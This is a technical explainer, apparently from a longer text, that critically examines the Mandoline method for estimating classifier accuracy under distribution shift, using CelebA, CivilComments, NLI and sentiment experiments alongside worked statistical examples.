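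With the accuracies assumed above, the estimate from such a sample has a standard error of about 0.9 points. An analyst would get the same precision by labelling about 560 target photographs and counting the correct answers. That number is smaller than the effective sample size of about 1,050, for the same reason as in the bank's case.

The standard error shrinks slowly as the source sample grows. It is 0.6 points with 20,000 photographs and still 0.19 with as many as CelebA contains. An average error of 0.16 is about what one would expect from a sample that large, but much of CelebA has to be used to train the models, so the result was probably somewhat lucky. A user with a few thousand labelled photographs should expect larger errors. Chance could also explain part of Mandoline's lead over the classifier weights, which was only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The improvement of 1.6 to 1.8 points over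 the unweighted accuracy is much harder to attribute to chance.

To calculate the weights, the analyst also needs a rough estimate of the share of blurry photographs in the target. Checking 500 random target photographs for blur gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points. This adds only 0.13 points of uncertainty to the accuracy estimate, because the model's accuracy differs by 6.5 points between blurry and sharp photographs. The source has few labelled blurry photographs, and collecting more of them would improve the estimate far more than collecting more unlabelled target photographs.

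### An easy case by construction

With a single accurate slice, Mandoline gives the same weights as simple frequency reweighting, as Chen and colleagues point out. Its fitting method chooses a weight u for sharp photographs and v for blurry ones to

maximise 0.70 log u + 0.30 log v, subject to 0.99u + 0.01v = 1.

The solution is u = 0.70 / 0.99 and v = 0.30 / 0.01, which an analyst could have found by dividing the shares. The experiment therefore tests weighting by a relevant group, which pollsters have long done. It does not test the parts of Mandoline that deal with several overlapping or inaccurate slices.

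The comparison also favours the slice, because the researchers created the shift by changing the share of photographs with a particular label and then gave Mandoline the same label. Within each cell, the source and target photographs should differ only by chance, so the condition of stable accuracy holds almost by design. A real change in the data rarely affects only one property, and the user has to guess which ones it affects.

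Suppose the target photographs come from a cheap camera that also performs badly in the dark. Of the blurry photographs, 10% are dark in the source and 50% in the target. The model is right on 92% of the well-lit blurry photographs and 82% of the dark ones, so its accuracy on all blurry photographs is 91% in the source, as before, but 87% in the target. The estimate is still 95.6%, while the true accuracy is 94.4%. The error of 1.2 points is the blurry share of 0.30 times the 4-point drop in accuracy on blurry photographs.

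Darkness belongs to h in this example. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the bias that results from leaving out such a property. In the blurry cell, the share of dark photographs rises by 40 percentage points, and darkness lowers accuracy by 10 points, so accuracy in that cell drops by 0.40 × 10 = 4 points. Leaving out a property causes little bias if its frequency within the cells hardly changes or if it hardly affects the model's accuracy.

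Adding darkness as a slice would remove this bias but make the estimate much less precise. Dark, blurry photographs make up 0.1% of the source and 15% of the target, so each would get a weight of 150. The effective sample size would fall from about 10% of the source sample to about 4%. If the source had 10,000 photographs, the estimate of the model's accuracy on 15% of the target would come from only ten of them.

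### How reliable the "blurry" label is

The "blurry" label is a rather poor measure of blur. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 CelebA images independently. The two disagreed about blur on 118 of them, compared with 3 for eyeglasses.

Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph of a face, sometimes with different editing. CelebA labels 300 of these 10,136 images as blurry. In 154 pairs, only one image has the label, so when one image of a pair was labelled blurry, the other was too only about half the time. On the researchers' measure, where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random labelling, "blurry" scored 0.53, the worst of the 40 attributes. Some of the differences may be real, since copies of a photograph can differ in sharpness if websites compressed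 them differently.

These inconsistencies have little effect in the CelebA experiment because the shift was in the "blurry" label itself. Even if the "blurry" cell contains some sharp photographs, their proportion is about the same in the source and the target. If the camera really changed, the actual amount of blur would shift, and mistakes in the labels would matter.

A user whose photographs come without such labels would need software to detect blur. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports how one blur classifier performed on CelebA's validation set. The classifier flagged 65% of the photographs labelled blurry, and about 59% of all the photographs it flagged were labelled blurry. Together with its overall accuracy of 96%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the sharp photographs.

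This small rate of false alarms would make the estimate inaccurate. In a source where only 1% of the photographs are blurry, only about 22% of those flagged would really be blurry, compared with about 92% in the target. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under evaluation, the model's accuracy on flagged photographs is about 96% in the source but 91.5% in the target. Weighting by the flags would give an estimate of 97.2%, which corrects only 0.3 of the 1.9 points. To correct the rest, the analyst would need to know the detector's error rates and adjust the weights for them.

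## Toxic comments: many overlapping and imperfect groups

The blurry photographs needed only one slice, defined by the same label that had shifted. Most users of Mandoline will have several overlapping slices, and slicing functions that make mistakes. Chen and colleagues study such a case with CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic". Eight more labels record which identity groups, such as men or women, each comment mentions, and a comment can mention several. A user without these labels would have to search for keywords, which would miss some mentions and flag some comments wrongly.

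### From eight slices to 256 cells

With k slices, the maximum number of cells is 2ᵏ, which is 256 for eight slices and over a million for twenty. An analyst can find each cell's weight by counting, as in the bank's case. This simple reweighting needs no further assumptions about the slices, but many cells will contain few examples or none.

Suppose that each of eight identities appears in 5% of comments, independently of the others. A comment that mentions three particular groups and no others turns up about once in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 comments could easily contain none or three, so the estimated share has a relative standard error of about 100%. If the analyst knows that the slices are independent, they can estimate the eight shares separately and multiply them. Each estimate uses all 10,000 comments, so the product has a relative standard error of about 8%. Chen and colleagues make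 this argument for independent slices in an appendix. Real slices usually depend on each other somewhat, so Mandoline lets the user specify which ones do and treats the rest as independent.

Noisy weights do less harm than one would expect from these numbers. If the analyst counts the examples in each cell and measures accuracy on the same source sample, random errors in the source shares cancel out. When a cell happens to contain too few examples, each one gets a higher weight, so their total weight still equals the cell's share of the target. The model therefore helps most with cells that have almost no source examples, because counting gives either a very uncertain accuracy estimate for them or none at all.

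### How Mandoline fits its weights

The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, takes the source and target data, the slicing functions, a graph and a set of correction matrices. Each slicing function returns 1 if it assigns an example to its slice and −1 if not. The graph links pairs of slices that depend on each other. The correction matrices describe how reliable the slicing functions are. We can ignore these matrices for now by assuming the functions make no mistakes.

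The algorithm first splits the labelled source data into two parts. It fits the weights on one part and measures the model's accuracy on the other. The fitting doesn't use the labels, so even without the split the weights could hardly adapt to predictions that happened to be correct. The split mainly makes the theory simpler, but it leaves only half of the labelled examples for estimating accuracy.

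Next, the algorithm uses the graph to turn each example's slice memberships g into a list of numbers, φ(g). The list contains the value of every slice and, for every linked pair, the product of the two values, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Chen and colleagues assume that each slice has at most one link, so eight slices give at most 8 + 4 = 12 numbers. They expect the user to know which slices to link, but mention methods for learning the graph from data.

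The weights then have the form

w(g) = exp(δ · φ(g)) / Eₛ( exp(δ · φ(g)) ),

where δ contains one coefficient for each number in the list, and δ · φ(g) is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their coefficients. The denominator makes the weights average 1. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of separate contributions, which is why statisticians call this form log-linear. Belonging to an unlinked slice with coefficient δᵢ multiplies an example's weight by exp(2δᵢ), whatever other slices it belongs to.

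Each coefficient is a parameter of the target distribution minus the same parameter of the source distribution. A link therefore affects the weights only if the dependence differs between the two distributions. If comments about women often mention men too, and this tendency is equally strong in both datasets, the coefficient for that pair is zero.

To choose δ, Mandoline uses KLIEP's criterion, which for log-linear weights becomes

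maximise Eₜ( δ · φ(g) ) − log Eₛ( exp(δ · φ(g)) ).

This is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The algorithm replaces both expectations with averages over the data. Finally, it averages w · c over the second part of the source data, where c again marks a correct answer. Chen and colleagues also self-normalised the weights in their experiments.

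Some slicing functions apply to only part of the data. For example, a rule that uses pronouns to classify comments as being about a man or a woman can't classify a comment without pronouns. Mandoline allows such a function to abstain by returning 0, and its model includes abstention as a third possible value, so the user doesn't have to count these comments as outside the slice.

### Matching the target's averages

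The derivative of the objective with respect to δ shows what the fitted weights achieve. It is

Eₜ(φ) − Eₛ( φ · exp(δ · φ) ) / Eₛ( exp(δ · φ) ) = Eₜ(φ) − Eₛ(w · φ).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so Eₛ(w · φ) = Eₜ(φ), which means the weighted source data has the same average as the target data for every slice and every linked pair. If 40% of the target comments mention women, then the source comments that mention women carry 40% of the total weight. If a slice occurs in the target but never in the source, no weights can match the averages, so the problem has no solution.

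Pollsters get the same result by raking, the simplest procedure in the study by Mercer, Lau and Kennedy described earlier. They scale respondents' weights until the age groups have the right shares, then do the same for education, which puts the age groups slightly off again, and repeat until all the shares match. If the weights start out equal, each respondent's final weight is a product of factors, one for each characteristic, which is the log-linear form. Only one set of weights of this form gives all the right shares, so Mandoline without noise correction produces the same weights as raking. Linking two slices corresponds to raking on combinations of two characteristics, such as age by education.

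Raking matches only the averages it is given, so it can get the share of comments in each combination of slices wrong. In the following example, the slices record whether a comment mentions women and whether it mentions religion. Each topic appears in 20% of the source comments and 40% of the target comments. The two topics are independent in the source, but they usually occur together in the target.

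| | Neither | Women only | Religion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Share of target | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Weight without a link | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Weighted share without a link | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Weight with a link | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 7.5 |

The source accuracy is 92.4% and the target accuracy is 86.5%. Without a link between the two topics, each topic has the correct weighted share of 40%, but comments that mention both get only 16% of the weight instead of 30%. The estimate is 88.6%, 2.1 points too high. Adding the link corrects the weights in all four cells and makes the estimate exact.

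Wrong cell weights can still give a correct estimate. Suppose the model were right on 85% of the comments that mention both topics, so that each topic lowers accuracy by 5 points whether or not the other is present. The target accuracy and the estimate without a link would then both be 91%. When the effects of the slices on accuracy add up, the average accuracy depends only on how common each slice is, and raking matches those frequencies. The user therefore needs a link only for slices whose dependence changes and whose effects on accuracy don't add up.

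### Correcting for unreliable slicing functions

A keyword search only approximates whether a comment is about men. Here g is the true property and g̃ is the slicing function's output. For each slice, the user supplies one correction matrix for the source and one for the target. Each matrix contains the probabilities that the property is really present or absent, given the output. The user can estimate these by checking some examples by hand, or choose them according to how far they trust the rule. Two probabilities determine each matrix, so eight slices require 32 numbers. A matrix has no effect if its probabilities imply that the output is always right.

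Mandoline uses these probabilities in three places. In the first term of the objective, it replaces δ · φ(g) for each target example with its expected value given the slice outputs. It does the same with exp(δ · φ(g)) for the source examples in the second term. After fitting a weight for each combination of true properties, it gives every source example the expected weight

ŵ(x) = Eₛ( ŵ(g) | g̃(x) ).

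Suppose that a slicing function fires, meaning that it returns 1, on 10% of source comments and 40% of target comments. In both datasets, the property is present in 90% of the comments on which the function fires and in 5% of the others. The property's share of the source is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%, and its share of the target is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39%. The weight is 0.39 / 0.135 ≈ 2.89 for a comment with the property and 0.61 / 0.865 ≈ 0.71 for one without it. Since Mandoline knows only the outputs, it averages these weights:

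- where the function fires: 0.90 × 2.89 + 0.10 × 0.71 ≈ 2.67
- where it does not: 0.05 × 2.89 + 0.95 × 0.71 ≈ 0.81

Without the correction, the weights would be 0.40 / 0.10 = 4 and 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67. The correction moves both weights closer to 1, so reweighting changes the estimate less.

### Whether the correction helps

In this example, the smaller adjustment makes the estimate worse. Suppose the model is right on 70% of comments with the property and 90% of those without it, regardless of the slicing function's output. Its target accuracy is then 0.39 × 70% + 0.61 × 90% = 82.2%. The uncorrected weights give exactly this figure, because comments with the same function output are equally likely to have the property in both datasets. The model's accuracy is therefore 72% where the function fires and 89% where it does not, in both the source and the target. The corrected weights give 84.5%,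 which is 2.3 points too high.

The problem is that all comments on which the function fires get the same average weight. Among these comments, those with the property should get more weight, and the model also does worse on them. Averaging the weights removes this correlation between weight and error.

Equal matrices are also rather implausible here. They would require the function to detect the property in 67% of the source comments that have it but 92% of the target comments that do, and its false-alarm rate to rise from 1.2% to 6.6%. A fixed list of keywords is more likely to keep roughly the same detection and false-alarm rates, in which case the matrices must differ. Similarly, a positive medical test is more often correct when the disease is more common. Equal matrices would make sense if the slicing function itself had caused the shift, for example because someone had collected the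 target comments by searching for the keywords.

If the detection and false-alarm rates do stay the same, the function can fire on 40% of the target comments only if about 59% of them have the property. The correct target matrix then says that the property is present in 99% of the comments on which the function fires and in 33% of the others. With this matrix, the corrected weights are 4 and 0.67, the same as without any correction. The reason is that

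Eₛ( pₜ(g) / pₛ(g) | g̃ ) = Σ pₛ(g | g̃) · pₜ(g) / pₛ(g) = pₜ(g̃) / pₛ(g̃)

whenever the probability of each output given the property is the same in both datasets. The target accuracy is now 78.1%, because more comments have the property than before, but the estimate is still 82.2%. The same would happen with the blur detector described earlier, because its error rates were also the same in both sets. Mandoline's correction would leave its estimate at 97.2%.

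An analyst can remove this error with a different calculation. If the slicing function's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the observed source accuracies of 72% and 89% are mixtures of the accuracies with and without the property, which we can call a and b:

0.90a + 0.10b = 72% and 0.05a + 0.95b = 89%.

The solution is a = 70% and b = 90%. Combining these with the property's 59% share of the target gives the correct 78.1%. This is equivalent to using weights of about 6.4 and 0.40, which are further from 1 than the uncorrected weights. The calculation is sensitive to errors in the matrices, particularly for rare properties, where a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect.

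Mandoline's correction is useful when a slicing function is more reliable on one dataset than the other. Suppose 9% of comments are about men in both datasets, and a keyword rule catches them all. The rule fires on 10% of source comments but 20% of target comments, because many target comments discuss a popular film with "men" in its title. Without the correction, comments that trigger the rule get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0.89, as if comments about men had become more common. With the right matrices, every comment gets a weight of 1, because the share of comments about men has not changed.

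The user needs to know both matrices to distinguish these cases. Checking a few hundred comments by hand in each dataset would give a rough estimate, since the checker only has to judge whether each comment has the property, not whether it is toxic.

Chen and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation. They generated the properties and the slice outputs from the model that Mandoline assumes, and varied how strongly the two correlated. Mandoline had a lower error with the correction than when it treated every slice as perfect, so the correction can help when the data follow the model. The reported experiments on real data did not use it, so there is no evidence yet that it helps with the kinds of mistakes that keyword rules make.

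### A bound on the total error

Theorem 1 of the paper limits the difference between Mandoline's estimate and the true target accuracy. With probability at least 1 − ε, and with the source data split into equal halves, the error is at most the sum of three terms:

- Σ pₜ(g) · | pₜ(h | g) − pₛ(h | g) |
- r · M · Σᵢ ( ηₜ,ₘₐₓ / (1 − ηₜ,ₘᵢₙ) + ηₛ,ₘₐₓ / (1 − ηₛ,ₘᵢₙ) )
- M̂ · (C + 1) · √( ln(4/ε) / nₛ )

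The sum over g and h accounts for the properties h that the user has missed. It is zero if, among examples with the same known properties, the missed properties are equally common in the source and the target. The term ignores how much a missed property affects accuracy, so it can greatly overstate the error. In the earlier example of the cheap camera, darkness became 40 percentage points more common among the blurry pictures, which made up 30% of the target. The term is then 0.30 × (0.40 + 0.40) = 24 percentage points, while the actual error was 1.2 points.

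The η terms measure errors in the correction matrices. For each badly corrected slice i, ηₛ,ₘᵢₙ and ηₛ,ₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest relative errors among the entries of its source matrix, and the other two η terms are the corresponding errors for its target matrix. M is the largest exact weight for any combination of properties, so errors in the matrices can harm the estimate more when the shift is large.

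The last term covers sampling error. It contains the largest fitted weight M̂, the number of source examples nₛ and a constant C that depends on the source distribution and the performance measure. Like the worst-case bounds of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, it is much larger than the typical error. With 10,000 source examples and a largest weight of 30, it is at least 63 points at 95% confidence, compared with a standard error of 0.9 points in the worked example of the blurry photographs. Unlike a bound for weights on all the features, it applies whenever the source contains every cell found in the target, because the number of cells is finite and the weights therefore have a maximum.

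The factor r describes how much wrong matrices can inflate the largest weight. Chen and colleagues define it as the product, over the badly corrected slices, of

(1 + ηₜ,ₘₐₓ) / (1 − ηₛ,ₘᵢₙ),

and the proof ends with the same expression. However, the smallest source error is the wrong quantity for a worst case. Suppose that a property is present in 20% of the source examples on which the slicing function fires and in 2% of the others, but the user enters 10% and 1%. The estimated source share of the property is half what it should be, so its weight doubles. The smallest relative error in the matrix is only 1%, for the entry that should be 98% and is 99%. With a perfect target matrix, r is therefore 1.01, although the largest weight has doubled. Replacing ηₛ,ₘᵢₙ with ηₛ,ₘₐₓ, which is 50% here, gives the right factor of 2. The denominators in the second term appear to need the same change.

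The theorem has a more important gap. If the user has missed nothing and all the matrices are right, the first two terms are zero, and the error should disappear as the data grow. But the example with stable detection and false-alarm rates meets both conditions, and its estimate stays 4.1 points too high however much data there is. For unreliable slices, the bound seems to need another condition, such as that the true property makes no difference to the model's accuracy once the slicing function's output is known. When the slicing functions are perfect, the output and the property are the same, so the problem does not arise.

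### Results on the comments

For the classifier, Chen and colleagues took BERT, a widely used language model, and trained it further on CivilComments to recognise toxicity. They used the validation set as the source and made three shifted test sets as targets. For each one, they kept a different proportion of the comments in each cell, so some identities became more common and others rarer. The table gives the average estimation errors in percentage points.

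| Estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Source accuracy without weights | 1.62 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.25 |
| Least-squares fitting (uLSIF) | 0.39 |
| Mandoline with the identity labels | 0.12 |
| Mandoline with keyword slices | 0.10 |
| Classifier weights on the text features | 0.03 |

The paper's tables give 0.12 for Mandoline with the identity labels, but one passage gives 0.16. By either figure, Mandoline removed at least 90% of the error. Classifier weights did better, and so did simple reweighting by cell when it used the identity labels.

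The way the researchers created the shift helps to explain this. Source and target come from the same collection, and all the comments in a cell had the same chance of staying in the test set. The exact weight is therefore the same for every comment in a cell, and simple reweighting estimates these weights directly. Mandoline has to fit up to 256 different weights with at most 12 coefficients, so it can only approximate them. The experiment also lacks the conditions that make weights based on all the features unreliable, such as an irrelevant feature that separates the source from the target. Modeling the slices helps more when some cells are nearly empty, or when the two datasets also differ in ways that don't matter.

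The differences between the best methods are too small to rank them with confidence. If a model is right on 90% of comments, its accuracy on 50,000 of them has a standard error of 0.13 points even without weights, about as large as Mandoline's error. All the methods used the same comments, so they share some of this random error, but three test sets are still very few for a comparison.

For the keyword slices, Chen and colleagues wrote a rule for each identity. The rule for men, for example, flags comments that contain "male", "man" or "men". They compared the rules with the identity labels using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that mention the group) and recall (the share of comments mentioning the group that the rule flags). The rules averaged an F1 of 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

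The estimate was no less accurate with the keywords, although one would expect their mistakes to make it less accurate. Suppose an identity makes up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, and its rule has a precision and recall of 90% in the source. If the rule's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in the target, weighting by its output makes only about 79% of the necessary correction. If the same held for all eight identities, about 0.3 of the original 1.62 points of error would remain, rather than 0.10.

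Chen and colleagues suggest that the keywords capture the relevant shift better than the labels do. This is possible because a classifier may react to the word "men" itself, whether or not a human reader would say the comment is about men. If accuracy depends on the word, then it is right to weight by the word, even where it disagrees with the identity label. But a difference of 0.02 points is no evidence for this explanation, since chance could easily produce it. The result shows that simple keyword rules can be good enough when they detect the identities that shift.

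## Language inference and film reviews: groups built from the model's own confidence

Chen and colleagues also tested Mandoline on a shift they had not created, between two collections of sentence pairs that differ in too many ways to list. They made the slices from the evaluated model's outputs, which respond to many kinds of change at once.

### Nine slices for any three-class model

The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "A man plays the guitar on stage", then "A man is making music" is an entailment, "The man is asleep" is a contradiction and "The man is famous" is neutral. The source data was the validation set of SNLI, 10,000 sentence pairs from a single genre of text. The target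 data was 9,815 pairs from MNLI, which covers several genres.

For each pair, the model gives a probability for each of the three classes. Three slices record which class has the highest probability. The other six sort the predictions by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where log is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10 when all three classes are equally likely. Each slice covers a band 0.2 wide. Here are two invented predictions:

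| Probabilities | Entropy | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.030 + 0.078 + 0.046 ≈ 0.15 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 | 1.0 to 1.2 |

Every example belongs to exactly one class slice and one entropy slice, so there are at most 3 × 6 = 18 cells instead of 2⁹ = 512. If the model is unsure more often on the target data, the source examples on which it is unsure get more weight. The model usually makes more mistakes on those examples, so the estimated accuracy falls. Each model has its own slices and weights because they depend on its predictions.

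### Results for eight models

Chen and colleagues evaluated eight publicly available models. They estimated standard accuracy over the three classes and binary accuracy, which treats neutral and contradiction as one class. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Estimate | Standard: average | Standard: maximum | Binary: average | Binary: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy without weights | 6.2 | 15.6 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
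| Classifier weights on the text features | 5.5 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| Kernel mean matching | 5.7 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Least-squares fitting (uLSIF) | 6.4 | 16.0 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Mandoline | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Mandoline roughly halved the average error, while the weights based on text features hardly helped or made it worse. But Mandoline's average error of 3.6 points is still large. An analyst could expect the same error from labelling about 65 random MNLI pairs and counting the correct answers, and those labels would work for all eight models. Chance cannot explain errors this large, because a model's accuracy on nearly 10,000 pairs has a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

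For seven of the eight models, Mandoline correctly predicted whether standard accuracy would rise or fall. The exception was a BART model whose accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.2%, while Mandoline estimated a slight fall to 87.3%. The classifier weights predicted a rise for all eight models, which was wrong for three.

A user may care more about which model is best than about exact accuracies. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues report a tau of 0.786, which means Mandoline ordered 25 of the 28 pairs correctly. The three mistakes were all among the top three models, whose accuracies were about a point apart.

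This tau matches the paper's figures for binary accuracy. The figures for standard accuracy give a tau of 0.50, because Mandoline ranks the worst model fourth. Ranking the models by unweighted source accuracy also gives 0.50 for both measures, so reweighting improved the ranking only for binary accuracy.

### The slices matter more than the algorithm

To find out where the improvement came from, Chen and colleagues also ran the other methods on the nine slices. These are the maximum errors for standard accuracy, in percentage points:

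| Method | On the text features | On the nine slices |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| Least-squares fitting (uLSIF) | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Simple reweighting by cell | – | 5.9 |
| Mandoline | – | 5.9 |

Simple reweighting, which only counts the examples in each cell, had the same maximum error as Mandoline, including on binary accuracy, where it was 2.7 points for both. Counting works well here because the 10,000 source examples fall into 18 cells, an average of more than 500 per cell. Kernel mean matching's error fell from 14.6 to 5.9 points just from using the slices instead of the text features. So most of the gain came from the slices, and a user could have had it without Mandoline's fitting procedure.

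The other two methods did badly even with the slices. The classifier's poor result is surprising, because logistic regression fits weights of the same form as Mandoline's, and the two gave almost identical estimates for the blurry photographs. Chen and colleagues note that logistic regression does worse than Mandoline's method when the true weights do not have this form. But simple reweighting assumes no particular form and still had the same maximum error as Mandoline, so the form of the true weights may not be the explanation.

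### The assumption of stable confidence

With these slices, the condition of stable accuracy within each cell requires the model to be right equally often on source and target examples with the same prediction and confidence. Vocabulary, sentence length, topic and other features may change between SNLI and MNLI, but they must affect accuracy only by changing what the model predicts or how confident it is.

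The model does not have to be calibrated. If it assigns a probability of 99% to a group of answers but gets only 90% of them right on the source data, the estimate uses 90%. The estimate goes wrong when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes on the new data. In the following invented example, a model becomes more overconfident on unfamiliar text.

| | Confident predictions | Unsure predictions |
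|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy in source | 95% | 65% |
| Accuracy in target | 88% | 60% |

The source accuracy is 89%. The estimate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% = 83%, but the true target accuracy is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 60% = 76.8%. The estimate is 6.2 points too high because it accounts for the larger share of unsure predictions but not for the additional mistakes at each level of confidence. If the unfamiliar text had not lowered the model's confidence, the shares would have stayed at 80% and 20%, and the estimate would have stayed at 89%.

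Even under covariate shift, a model's accuracy at a given confidence level can change, because the mix of inputs within a cell can change, as in the earlier example of hats in blurry photographs. For example, a model may predict contradiction with high confidence whenever it sees the word "not". If "not" appears mostly in real contradictions in the source data but in all kinds of sentences in the target data, those predictions will be less accurate on the target. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) points out that models calibrated on source data often give unreliable confidence estimates under covariate shift.

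Wide bands can cause a similar error. The lowest band contains every prediction with a probability of about 96% or more. If most of these probabilities are close to 100% in the source but close to 96% in the target, accuracy within the band may be lower in the target, even if accuracy at each exact confidence level is the same in both. Narrower bands would reduce this error but leave fewer source examples in each.

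### A BERT model that lost 16 points

A BERT model trained on SNLI had the largest drop in accuracy in the experiment, from 89.5% on the SNLI pairs to 73.9% on the MNLI pairs. Mandoline estimated 79.9%, so it predicted 9.6 of the 15.6 points lost. Its error was 6.0 points by these figures, slightly more than the published maximum of 5.9. The classifier weights predicted a rise to 91.8%.

According to the formula for the error that remains after reweighting, the missing 6 points should come mostly from the average drop in accuracy within cells. The model was right less often on MNLI than on SNLI when it made the same prediction with about the same confidence.

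Desai and Durrett (2020) provide independent evidence for this in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They also trained BERT on SNLI, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% on SNLI to 73.5% on MNLI. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. This calibration error rose from 2.5 to 7.0 percentage points. They also looked for the temperature that gives the best calibration. Dividing the model's raw scores by a higher temperature before turning them into probabilities makes the model less confident. The best temperature was 1.20 on SNLI and 1.41 on MNLI, which suggests BERT was more overconfident on MNLI. For the related model RoBERTa, calibration error rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, so how much calibration worsens depends on the model.

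The other models show the same effect in reverse. Judging by their names, five of the eight were trained on MNLI but not on SNLI, so the target data is closer to their training data than the source data is.

| Model | Training data | SNLI accuracy | Mandoline's estimate | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 89.5% | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| BART | MNLI | 87.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| BERT | MNLI | 78.6% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
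| DistilBERT | MNLI | 74.8% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| ALBERT | MNLI | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.1% |
| SqueezeBERT | MNLI | 76.2% | 77.8% | 82.9% |

The five MNLI models gained 6.1 points on average, but the estimates rose by only 1.9. All five estimates were 2.9 to 5.2 points too low, while the estimate for the SNLI model was too high. One explanation that fits all six cases is that, at a given confidence, a model is right more often on the kind of data it was trained on.

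Someone who deploys a model on new data is usually in the situation shown in the first row, because the labelled source data tends to resemble the training data. This kind of estimate is therefore likely to be too high for them. The average error in the experiment is a poor guide to their situation, since only one of the eight models was trained on SNLI alone. That model also accounts for almost half of Mandoline's total improvement. Without it, the average error would have fallen only from 4.9 to 3.3 points.

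### From film reviews to tweets and products

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of slices for three models that classify film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. With two classes, the entropy can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, so only four of the six bands can contain examples. The source data was the IMDB test set, and the four targets were other collections of positive or negative texts. The errors are in percentage points.

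| Target data | Average error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews that people edited to reverse their sentiment | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The result on the tweets is the most impressive, because accuracy fell by up to 23 points and no estimate was off by more than 5.6. The tiny error on the Amazon reviews was probably partly luck. That test used only 2,000 reviews, and with a sample that small, the measured accuracy of a model that is right on 90% of reviews has a standard error of about 0.7 points. All three models also classified the same reviews, so their errors are not independent.

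The results do not include the error of the unweighted source accuracy, which makes the smaller shifts hard to judge. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) reports this error for BERT models that went from IMDB to Yelp. It averaged only 2.6 points, less than Mandoline's 3.8. The comparison is loose because the models and samples differ, but reweighting may not have helped with the Yelp reviews at all.

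The same paper tested six shifts between IMDB, Yelp and the film site Rotten Tomatoes. One of its methods, thresholded confidence, counts how many target predictions exceed a confidence threshold chosen on the source data. In the three cases where the unadjusted error was largest, this method reduced it from 4.4–9.4 points to 3.3–5.8. In the other three, it raised the error from 2.4–2.6 points to 2.7–3.2. Confidence was useful for detecting a large drop in accuracy, but the method's own error was too large for it to detect small changes.

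### Newer tests, including language models

Mandoline's experiments used models available in 2021, but more recent work also supports combining confidence with the predicted class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested accuracy estimates on 197 kinds of shift in image classification, including photographs of skin lesions from different sites. Adjusting all predictions by a single temperature left the models overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. Adjusting each class separately made the estimates more accurate.

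Large language models write long answers instead of choosing from a few classes, so an answer has no single entropy to sort into bands. Instead, there is an entropy at each step, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) summarises these entropies in a few statistics for each answer, such as the mean and the maximum. It trains a small classifier on labelled answers to predict from these statistics whether an answer is correct, then averages the classifier's predictions over the new questions. This is closely related to reweighting by entropy slices, which also measures accuracy in the source at each level of confidence and averages it over the target. Both methods need the link between entropy and correctness to be the same in the source and the target.

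They tested nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. With labels from one set, the median error in estimated accuracy on the others was 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. With labels from four sets, it was 6 to 16 points. When the labelled data combined easy school problems with olympiad problems, the average error was 3 to 15 points, compared with 9 to 19 points when it combined two sets of medium difficulty. More complicated classifiers brought little benefit, and a threshold on a single entropy statistic often did better. As with the slices for SNLI, the choice of data and signal mattered more than the algorithm.

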